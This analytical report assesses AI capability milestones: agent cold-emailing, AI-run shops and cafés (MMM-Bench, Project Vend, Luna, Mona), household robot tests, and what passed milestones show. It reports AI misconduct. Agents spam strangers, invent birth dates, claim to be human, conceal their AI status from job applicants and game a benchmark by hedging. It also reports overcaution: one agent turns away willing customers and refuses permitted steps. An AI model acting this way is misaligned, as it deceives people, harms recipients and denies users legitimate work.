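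Time probably mattered as well. A person who sends a proposal on Monday can do something else until Thursday, but an agent with a 24-hour deadline and a loop that keeps prompting it for the next action may have nothing better to do than write to another stranger. Sending also gives the agent immediate evidence of activity, such as a higher number in the sent folder, whereas it can't tell from silence whether its message was unwelcome, unread or sent to an invented address.

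None of the goals took the recipient's attention into account. "Make as much money as you can" gives an agent no reason to stop at 100 emails if the next one takes almost no effort and might bring a sale. A person with the same instruction would usually worry about their reputation or feel embarrassed. An agent's restraint has to come from its training, its instructions or a limit in the scaffold.

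This explanation is an inference, because nobody has run the same agents with different deadlines or channels and compared the results. The model and its earlier choices must have mattered as well as the goal. In the second Bottleneck Labs trial, Saul gave up on cold email after 20 messages under the same instruction that led Hawk to write to hundreds of job seekers.

"An AI agent emails a stranger without being told to" is therefore a poor milestone. Models from 2025 have met it many times, and an agent with better judgement might do it less often. Counting emails would be even worse, because it would rank Hawk above the version of Saul that wrote to Roberts and asked for permission.

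A more useful test would count the contacts that gave the agent something it needed and that the recipient was content to receive. Given what happened to Heifer's refusals, someone other than the agent would have to ask the recipients whether they were content. As with the calls about missing invoices, the organisers would have to publish every attempt.

The business benchmark MMM-Bench takes the simpler approach of banning cold outreach altogether. This protects the public, but it also keeps the test from measuring whether an agent knows when to write to someone uninvited. Agents sometimes should do this, and Damien Charlotin gave whistleblowing and seeking legal advice as examples in a comment on Schneier's post.

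## Can an AI agent run a business at a profit?

AI agents have made money from vending machines in offices, with people stocking the shelves and stepping in when something went wrong. They have done worse with whole businesses. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives agents real money and publishes the results, put agents in charge of a shop, a café and 15 online businesses. The online businesses all lost money, and neither the shop nor the café had made a profit at last report.

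### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In July 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed the best-known version of the money test, in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. He thought models had nearly passed the Turing test already, and he wanted to measure what AI could do in the world rather than whether it was intelligent.

Most of the work involves other people. The system could research and design a product by itself, but it would then have to deal with manufacturers and delivery companies, negotiate contracts and persuade customers to buy. A person would still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the documents. Suleyman set no limit on the approvals, so a person could make most of the decisions that determine whether the business succeeds by approving the product, the supplier and the price.

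The phrase "make $1 million" is also ambiguous. Fortune (2023) described the test in Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* as turning the $100,000 into $1 million, which suggests that the agent must end with ten times its starting money. If only sales counted, an agent could pass without making a profit. It could spend $100,000 on stock and advertising, take in $100,000 from customers, and repeat this every two weeks. After 20 weeks it would have sold $1 million of goods and still have only the original $100,000.

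Tenfold growth in a few months is extremely fast. If the money grows by the same proportion *g* each month for *m* months, then

(1 + *g*)ᵐ = 10, so *g* = 10^(1/*m*) − 1

This comes to 115% a month over three months, or 47% a month over six. At the slower rate, $100,000 becomes $147,000 after one month, $215,000 after two and $681,000 after five. If the agent reinvests everything each month, each dollar must return $1.47 after advertising, delivery, refunds and the platform's fees. It also has to find many more buyers each month, and the next ten thousand customers may not want a product that appealed to the first thousand.

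Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, so by this measure most people aren't intelligent either. That point is correct, and Suleyman can only reply that he wasn't trying to measure intelligence. We therefore learn very little from a failure, since plenty of experienced shopkeepers would fail too. Hackaday also objected that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass, given enough time. But the test allows only a few months and requires retail sales, and an investment that grows by 10% a year takes about 24 years to grow tenfold.

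Luck is a more serious problem, because an agent could pass without being good at business. Suppose an agent starts with $100,000 and makes fair bets until it has either $1 million or nothing. Its average final balance must be $100,000, so it reaches $1 million one time in ten. If 20 developers each let an agent try this, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. The retail requirement rules out casinos, but an agent can gamble in much the same way by spending its whole budget on one fashionable toy. Requiring three passes in a row with different products would cut the gambler's chance to one in a thousand, but an agent skilled enough to succeed half the time would then usually fail too.

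In 2023 Suleyman thought that something like this could be "as little as two years away". He also wanted a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone used such a system in the real world. By 2025 agents were running small real businesses without any such pause, but they were nowhere near tenfold growth.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

*Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) from Andon Labs is similar to Suleyman's test but smaller in scale. In it, agents think up their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Andon Labs published the first results in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses.

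In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business began on 30 November with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. Its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. The product had to be something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

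All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. The losses and sales counts in the table come from Andon Labs, and the revenue figures come from Faisal. A model's revenue plus its losses is roughly what its businesses spent.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Median loss | $64 | $134 | $273 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |
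| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Approximate spending, all five businesses | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | $0 | $0.41 | $0.09 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers. It asked for human help 21 times, even though the rules excluded it.

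An agent that did nothing at all would have beaten all 15 businesses, because it would have kept its $1,000. Ranking by profit rewards inaction whenever the next dollar spent is likely to bring back less than a dollar, and Fable got back only 41 cents per dollar. Inaction is a degenerate solution in Steve Newman's sense, though a sensible one, since an owner whose advertisements lose money should stop buying them. But the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can build a business, and Astra's caution is little evidence of whether it can.

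Ranking by revenue would probably be worse, because an agent could win by spending $5 on advertising for every $1 of sales. A better rule might be to rank by profit but include only businesses with a minimum number of sales to strangers. Fable would have won under that rule, and Astra would not have been ranked.

Fable earned most of its money from two specialised services. Its energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, brought in $316, and its printed funeral programmes brought in $338. The funeral business took in more than any of the others but also had the largest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $840 to make two sales. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been about $128.

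Advertising explains much of the loss. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's average sale was about $63, so each click brought in about $1.08 on average. Any click that cost more than this lost money, even before the cost of the product. At the typical rate, a click would have brought in about $2.54.

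Bad luck is unlikely to explain the low rate. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at the typical rate of 4%. But the typical rate presumably includes established businesses with reviews and returning customers, which a three-day-old website lacks, so the comparison is weak evidence that Fable sells worse than a person would.

Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. It also twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not have. Fable refused to invent a birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". Neon's invented birth dates don't seem to have helped its sales.

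The ranking of the models by losses is uncertain because each ran only five businesses. Fable's results varied so much that in another run it could easily have finished behind Neon, or closer to Astra. The difference between 11 sales and one is better evidence, especially as four of Fable's five businesses sold something.

The results show that none of these models could reliably make a quick profit by starting with $1,000 and advertising to strangers. They leave open what would happen over three months, when an agent could drop its worst advertisements, collect reviews and spread its set-up costs over more sales. The published results include no human founders working under the same rules, though a person with $1,000 and 77 hours would probably lose money too.

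The true losses were larger than the ranking shows, because it leaves out the cost of running the models. In the Bottleneck Labs trial with seven agents, running the models cost nearly eight times as much as the agents spent.

According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. A return of 41 cents on the dollar is not especially close to breaking even. Better evidence for the company's optimism comes from its work on vending machines, which it has studied for longer.

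### Project Vend

Andon Labs started with a simulation. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. The best model so far, GPT-6 Astra, ended with an average of about $15,500 over five runs.

The company then worked with Anthropic on a real business, a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. The shop lost money. Claudius gave discounts freely, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

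Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found similar problems across the company's agents. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff intervened regularly. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered credits that worked like a loan on very bad terms, and seemed to focus more on the "trust and business scores" that a customer had asked it to include in every message.

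In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Better software let it see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

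It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the new models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions during the same phase and considered the new procedures among the most useful changes. Many employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Even with this improvement, the business could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the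 same weaknesses.

People still did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and they approved purchases because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself. They also stopped the agents from acting on bad decisions. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, until another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire and that the wage was illegally low. Both agents were also willing to agree to a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids.

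Claudius did worse with customers who set out to exploit it. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation, according to the account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs. The company decided that vending machines had become "too easy" (quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*) and moved on to a shop. That judgement seems fair when customers deal in good faith. An office vending machine also has a steady supply of customers nearby and needs no shop lease or counter staff.

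### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to make a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026). But Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

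Luna chose the products, designed the branding and commissioned a mural. It also decided that the shop needed staff, so it advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna then failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

Luna had to interview strangers by phone, compare their answers and choose whom to hire. At least one of its hires stayed for months. Felix Johnson told Moneywise that AI recruitment scams had made him wary, but that he came away from the interview "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised".

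Accounts differ on what Luna told applicants about being an AI. Daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, says Luna chose not to tell candidates when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000*, a summary of a news report, says the disclosure was delayed. Both could be right if Luna left the fact out at first and mentioned it later. Johnson found out at some point, since he said that "an AI hired me", but his remark does not show whether he knew before the interview.

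If the launch post's account is correct, some applicants may have agreed to talk to Luna because they thought a person was calling, which makes its success at recruiting somewhat weaker evidence that it can win people's cooperation. Insurers, by contrast, hung up on Muse when they heard that it was an AI.

It is hard to tell how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business*, a web page in Luna's name, in response to sceptics, one of whom had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. According to the page, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and schedules, mostly without human input, and asks the humans it calls "the Board" when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy.

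People greet customers and restock shelves at the store, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, a clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because he did not want to leave customers unattended. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

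Luna also handled the till, which seems to have made buying things slower. An SFGate reporter who visited in September had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for a soda called Olipop instead of buying it from the clerk. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. The shop had no other customers when he arrived, on a sunny weekday afternoon.

Early in the experiment, Luna calculated that the shop would need about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. By September it had $60,000 of its $100,000 left. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model, so Luna's forecast of a profit within three months was wrong.

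The full loss is probably more than $40,000, because Andon Labs probably paid the rent, the wages or both from other funds. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500. If the rent had come out of Luna's budget, only $2,500 of the $40,000 fall in that budget would be left to cover stock and two full-time workers, and the shop's small revenue could not have made up the difference.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and had to be reminded of it. Luna issued several warnings first, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. Most human managers would probably have reached the same decision sooner. The delay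 is more revealing than the dismissal, because a manager who has to be reminded of a rule cannot apply it consistently.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The company signed the lease and gave the space to Mona (lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). Mona then arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised jobs on LinkedIn (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It also designed the menu and interviewed the baristas.

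People make the coffee, prepare the food and serve customers. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the till and technical equipment but rarely visits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The reporter tried to speak to Mona through a telephone on the wall, but the phone didn't work, so a member of staff relayed the questions.

Mona was much worse at routine ordering than at setting up the business. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. It ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained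 that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed some of these mistakes on Mona's context window, the amount of text that a model can process at once. Once an order drops out of the window, Mona can't access it unless the scaffold has stored it elsewhere and brings it back. This could explain the repeated orders for gloves, but not the eggs, since Mona should have checked whether the kitchen had a stove before ordering them.

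If memory is the main problem, a better scaffold might solve much of it. A stock list that updates with every sale and delivery would show Mona how many gloves it had, and Claudius did better once it could always see what it had paid for its stock. A scaffold can't as easily supply knowledge of what to sell and to whom.

The café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). It had less than $5,000 left from a starting budget of over $21,000, but much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so it was reasonable at that point to hope that the finances would improve.

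*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. The café's takings have almost certainly fallen a long way since the spring, when it took roughly $200 a day or more. Ten customers would each have to spend at least $20 to match that.

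Novelty probably explains part of the early trade. Several visitors came because an AI ran the café, including a student who told Euronews (2026) that she wanted to see what an AI manager would be like. Mona listed novelty among the café's attractions. Money from curious visitors counts as revenue but, like sales of Racter's book, it is weak evidence of an AI's ability. Ordinary customers who come back every week would be better evidence.

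### Suppliers, staff and customers

Luna and Mona were good at getting people they could pay to work with them. Suppliers opened accounts for them, applicants accepted their job offers and an artist painted a mural. They have been much less successful with customers.

Agents seem to find it easy to contact people but hard to get results, though results seem to come more easily when the agent is a customer. A bakery has a good reason to answer an email from a café that wants to buy bread every day, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most of the strangers who got cold emails from agents had no such reason to reply. An agent with a budget can therefore look very capable in the first weeks of a business, when most of the work is spending money.

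The results do not show how much of the losses came from bad management and how much from the difficulty of the businesses. Many shops and cafés run by people lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs wrote in its September post that rent and wages made both of its businesses hard to run at a profit. To find out how much of the loss was Luna's fault, someone would have to give a human manager a similar shop and budget. Luna was clearly responsible for some of it, since a competent manager would schedule staff for opening day and would not make customers order a soda by phone.

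Model costs are a separate problem. A small café would normally pay a human manager more than it spends on an AI model, but Mona's café still needs people to do most of the physical work, and Mona's own costs can use up a whole day's takings. Cheaper models would help, but they would not bring in more customers, and a café with fewer than ten sales a day could not stay open for long even if its manager were free.

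Andon Labs expects the shop and the café to become profitable eventually, because it has seen them improve with each new model. In September it began offering Pion, the platform its agents run on, to outsiders through a waiting list. This should produce evidence from many more kinds of business, but the evidence will be useful only if owners also report the businesses that fail.

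## Can robots pass the household tests?

No robot is known to have passed either of the two best-known household tests, which are making coffee and doing the laundry in a stranger's home. By late 2026 robots could do most of the individual steps, and some had worked in homes they had never entered. But most published success rates are for short tasks, often ones the robot had practised. A person also steered at least one of the robots that cleaned customers' homes.

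### A cup of coffee in a stranger's house

The coffee test began in a 2007 interview, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quotes him at length. He described a machine that walks to a house, opens the door, takes a wrong turn, finds the kitchen and works out what might be a coffee machine. He thought people need 10 or 20 years to learn all this.

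According to the blog post, a robot need not learn anything, because programmers could write the skills in, as they had for chess. Wozniak thought a machine would have to watch people make coffee, and so far he has been closer to the truth. Many household robots now learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings. One "robot puppeteer", Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

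Wozniak set no rules, but a participant in the 2009 workshop in Tennessee supplied some, which appear in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts outside the front door. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers or special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask her questions, but nobody may physically help it. It must make the coffee to her taste and serve it in another room. Popular versions are shorter. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the machine only has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

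By 2015 Wozniak had turned his prediction into a challenge. *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015) reports that he invited inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. The test would be easier if an inventor could find out what Wozniak's kitchen was like and practise in a copy of it.

Steve Newman's laundry test, described in Second Thoughts, also requires unfamiliar houses, and the robot must do the job consistently in several of them. He would accept cleaning up or cooking a meal instead of laundry. Laundry involves more work than most robot videos show. A reader of the roboticist Benjie Holson's blog divided it into 13 steps, including hunting for children's socks, folding, emptying the lint screen and putting everything away.

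### Why the home must be unfamiliar

Developers can rehearse coffee-making in one kitchen, with the mug in the same place under the same lights, until the robot gets it right. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot may first have to discover that the coffee is in a biscuit tin or that the machine is switched off at the wall.

The Foresight write-up accepts that developers could load a database of every coffee maker on sale, but argues that they could not afford to program the movements for every combination of machine, container and worktop. It would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. The rules exclude this degenerate solution by requiring the robot to find the supplies and equipment in the house.

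Mistakes are also more likely in a strange kitchen. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part for a robot is recognising that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Suppose making coffee takes seven steps and a robot completes each one 90% of the time. Without second attempts, it finishes the whole job 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If it notices every mistake and can retry each step once, it completes each step 99% of the time and the whole job 93% of the time. However, some mistakes allow no second attempt, such as dropping and breaking the only coffee pot.

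### Holson's challenge tasks

In September 2025 Holson set robots 15 household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Robot sports had disappointed him, and he thought people cared more about chores. The tasks included folding an inside-out T-shirt, making a peanut butter sandwich, unlocking a door and washing a greasy pan. A robot had to work autonomously and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. Developers had to provide an uncut video at normal speed.

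Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, but robots completed nearly all 15 within three months. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots, completed most of them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits it with 11 tasks. The company's own *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes ten and does not count another, peeling an orange, because its robot used a metal tool and the rules forbade tools. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table, but Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand, and he still lists that version as unclaimed.

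On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Holson's rules required only one good video, so a robot could win a medal for a task it failed half the time.

Physical Intelligence gave its general robot model extra training for each task, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. A model with no previous robot experience received the same extra training and never succeeded. The general model's earlier training had therefore carried over to new tasks, which is evidence of generality. But a robot making coffee in a stranger's home would have to use the machine without hours of practice on it. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make the robot fail. He estimated that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

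Holson's second set of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes making a bed and taking out the trash. Readers had complained that a robot could pass the earlier cleaning tasks by waving a sponge, so one new task requires the robot to remove every trace of a ketchup spill. Another is to fry an egg and slide it onto a plate without breaking the yolk. Holson himself slides the egg out intact only two times out of three, so it would be unfair to expect a robot to succeed every time.

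He also stopped requiring videos at normal speed, because robot companies rarely post them. In December 2026 Tau Robotics showed a robot cooking its founder a burger and tidying up afterwards. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, notes that the company filmed this in one take and sped up the video fourfold. The task takes much longer than folding a T-shirt, but the video shows only one attempt and cannot on its own establish that nobody was controlling the robot.

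### Robots in homes they had not seen

Physical Intelligence had already tested an earlier model, π0.5, in unfamiliar homes in April 2025. Without a remote operator, its robots put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms. After training on recordings from about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in new rooms as a version trained in those rooms. This is encouraging for the coffee test because it suggests that developers don't need recordings from every kitchen. But the tasks were simpler than making coffee, and the robots made frequent mistakes.

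The largest trial in unfamiliar homes is probably Figure's. Adcock (2026), who runs the company, announced in September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without new training. He said the robots worked on their own. He posted four hours of video, an average of about eight minutes per home, which is long enough to make coffee but much too short to do a load of laundry.

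Adcock's announcement gives no success rate. If a robot had completed the same chore in all 30 homes without a failure, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be about 90%, which would be excellent evidence. If it had made several attempts in each home and the video showed only the best, the evidence would be much weaker. Rented homes may also be tidier than the lived-in houses Newman had in mind.

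Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes and reported that a robot using it succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors it had not seen, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), a Polish news report. The figure applies to Apple's own test, so it doesn't measure how often the robot could make coffee.

Tau Robotics has sent robots to clean customers' homes for $30 an hour. De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Present-Day Developments* in August that a San Francisco woman who tried the service thought the robot did a solid job, but a person was controlling it remotely. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in 2025, it also planned to have staff steer the robot through chores it had not learned. Like Meta's human callers, a remote operator can make a product useful while hiding how little the AI can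 do. But Tau's service shows that a robot's arms and hands are good enough for some housework when a person makes the decisions.

### The coffee test, step by step

1. **Knock and explain the visit.** A language model can handle the conversation easily. Opening a door is harder, and Physical Intelligence's robot could get through a self-closing one after training on that task. In the coffee test the householder opens the door, so the robot mainly has to find the bell and wait for an invitation.

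2. **Find the kitchen.** Figure's 30 homes are the best evidence that a robot can find its way around an unfamiliar house. Language models have also improved at navigation. In July 2026 Anthropic and Andon Labs had 15 models fly a small drone around an office to find and follow a particular person. Claude Fable 5 beat the results of a team of people and AI on four of the five parts of the task, according to *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running list of AI advances.

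3. **Find the coffee and a mug.** A robotic arm at the University of Edinburgh searched a kitchen for a mug, and worked out how to open drawers with mechanisms it had never encountered, as The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes. The researchers published the work in March 2025, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025). This is the closest match to the central part of the test, although an arm cannot walk in from the street.

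4. **Pick things up.** Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a whole humanoid robot. It picked objects up successfully 76% of the time from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor. If making coffee required four objects from shelves, a robot with the first of these rates would pick up all four on its first attempts only about a third of the time (0.763⁴).

5. **Make the coffee.** The Edinburgh arm measured out ground coffee in a fixed ratio. Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, filled an espresso machine's filter holder and pressed the coffee down during a demonstration that TechSpot described. Neither example shows a robot adjusting the coffee to a stranger's taste. Small movements also remain unreliable. Gemini Robotics 2 could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, which is a bad sign for jars and coffee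 pots with threaded lids.

6. **Pour it.** 1X showed NEO pouring tea in a July 2026 video. A video of one successful pour is weak evidence about an unfamiliar pot.

7. **Serve it in another room.** The robot has to carry a full cup through the house and find the right person. Andon Labs tested the second part in 2025 with Butter-Bench, in which a language model controls a robot vacuum cleaner. Its tasks include finding the package that probably contains butter, taking it to someone who may have moved, and waiting until that person has picked it up. The best model averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot. Those models are now old, and the drone results suggest that current ones would do better. The vacuum cleaner has no arms, so the benchmark measures a model's judgement and sense of space, but not its ability to carry coffee.

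A robot needs to be able to recover from a failure at any step. Google says the model that plans Gemini's actions can correct itself when a step fails and keep going for several minutes and hundreds of decisions. That is roughly the length of the coffee test. The list of AI advances includes success rates only for the short movements, not for these longer jobs.

### Has any robot passed?

As of early December 2026, there is no good public evidence that any robot has met either test as worded. Figure has come closest to meeting the requirement for an unfamiliar home, and its robots may have completed some whole chores in such homes. To pass the coffee test, a robot would also have to make coffee for a householder with no connection to the company, using the householder's own equipment and without physical help. To pass Newman's test, it would have to complete the laundry, or another substantial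 chore, in several people's actual homes.

Robots have yet to combine abilities they have mostly shown separately. Physical Intelligence's robots handled difficult objects after practising each task. Figure's worked in new homes, though its announcement included no success rate, and Tau's cleaned a customer's home with a person in control. Better hands would help, since one robot could not get its gripper into a shirt sleeve. But a remote operator can do useful housework with existing robots, so much of the remaining difficulty must be in the software for perceiving the room, choosing the next movement and detecting mistakes.

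Robots will probably pass the coffee test before the laundry test. Making coffee takes minutes instead of hours, and most of the objects involved keep their shape when a robot picks them up. A company that can rent 30 homes could easily afford to organise a proper attempt. It would need to find 20 volunteers whose kitchens its staff had never seen, have the robot try once in each home with nobody controlling it, and publish all 20 results.

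## How much does a passed milestone show about general capability?

If a robot made coffee for 20 strangers in 20 unfamiliar kitchens without failing, that would be very good evidence that it can make coffee in people's homes, and fairly good evidence that it could make tea. It would be almost no evidence that the robot could do a small firm's accounts.

A passed milestone shows that a system can do a particular thing under particular conditions. Whether it also shows general capability depends mostly on how else the system could have passed. Systems could usually pass the phone call, email and small business milestones of 2025 and 2026 in several ways that didn't require general capability.

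### The argument for milestones

A real task combines abilities that benchmarks often test separately. An agent could handle each step of the missing-invoice errand well in isolation and still lose track of the errand as a whole. Real tasks are also hard to prepare for, because developers can't predict details such as which supplier will send a quotation by mistake. Completing the errand is useful even if the agent is good at nothing else, because the bakery gets the invoice it needs.

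Formal benchmarks are weaker than real-world milestones in several respects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often compare a model with earlier models instead of with people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. In July 2026, Mercor (2026), the company behind the APEX-Agents benchmark, found that models were raising their scores by hedging their answers heavily, which it named "scattergunning". It has since changed the benchmark so that noncommittal answers earn no credit. Hedging would not help an agent asked to obtain an invoice, because the agent passes only if the right document arrives.

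These are good reasons to use milestones alongside benchmarks. But a machine may not need all the abilities that a person uses to do the same task, as was the case with chess.

### From "it did X" to "it is generally capable"

A little probability makes the problem clearer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent is generally capable, treating this for simplicity as a yes-or-no question. A generally capable agent would pass a certain milestone 90% of the time, and a less general one would pass with probability *q*. After a pass, the observer should believe that the agent is generally capable with probability

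(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *q*)

If *q* is 5%, the answer is 67%, so the pass is strong evidence. If *q* is 60%, the answer is 14%, and the observer has learned very little. A milestone is therefore more informative the harder it is to pass without general capability. Steve Newman's rule against degenerate solutions is meant to keep *q* low, but several things can raise it.

Specialised software can pass a milestone without being generally capable. Google's Duplex could book a restaurant table in 2018, although it could hold a natural conversation about only a few subjects. Someone listening to a recording of a successful booking could not tell whether the caller was Duplex or Gemini, which can also ask a shop about its stock. A tester could address this by giving the system a second, unannounced task, as the judge in Andrew Ng's test could.

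People may also have supplied the hard parts. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it succeeded. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a considerable achievement, but people still choose the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and those decisions are a large part of research. Similarly, if Alex Finn had already given Henry a phone account, he had removed one of the main obstacles to its call.

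Selecting which attempts to publish can make a success nearly worthless as evidence. If the less general agent passes on only 5% of attempts but its developer publishes the best of 20, the chance of at least one success is 64%. A generally capable agent would almost certainly succeed at least once too, so the observer's estimate that the agent is generally capable should rise from 10% to about 15%, rather than to the 67% justified by success on a single attempt.

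This can happen even if everyone is honest. If 10,000 people leave agents running overnight and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something startling, about ten owners will have a story to post in the morning, and the other 9,990 or so will have nothing to post.

### Uneven ability

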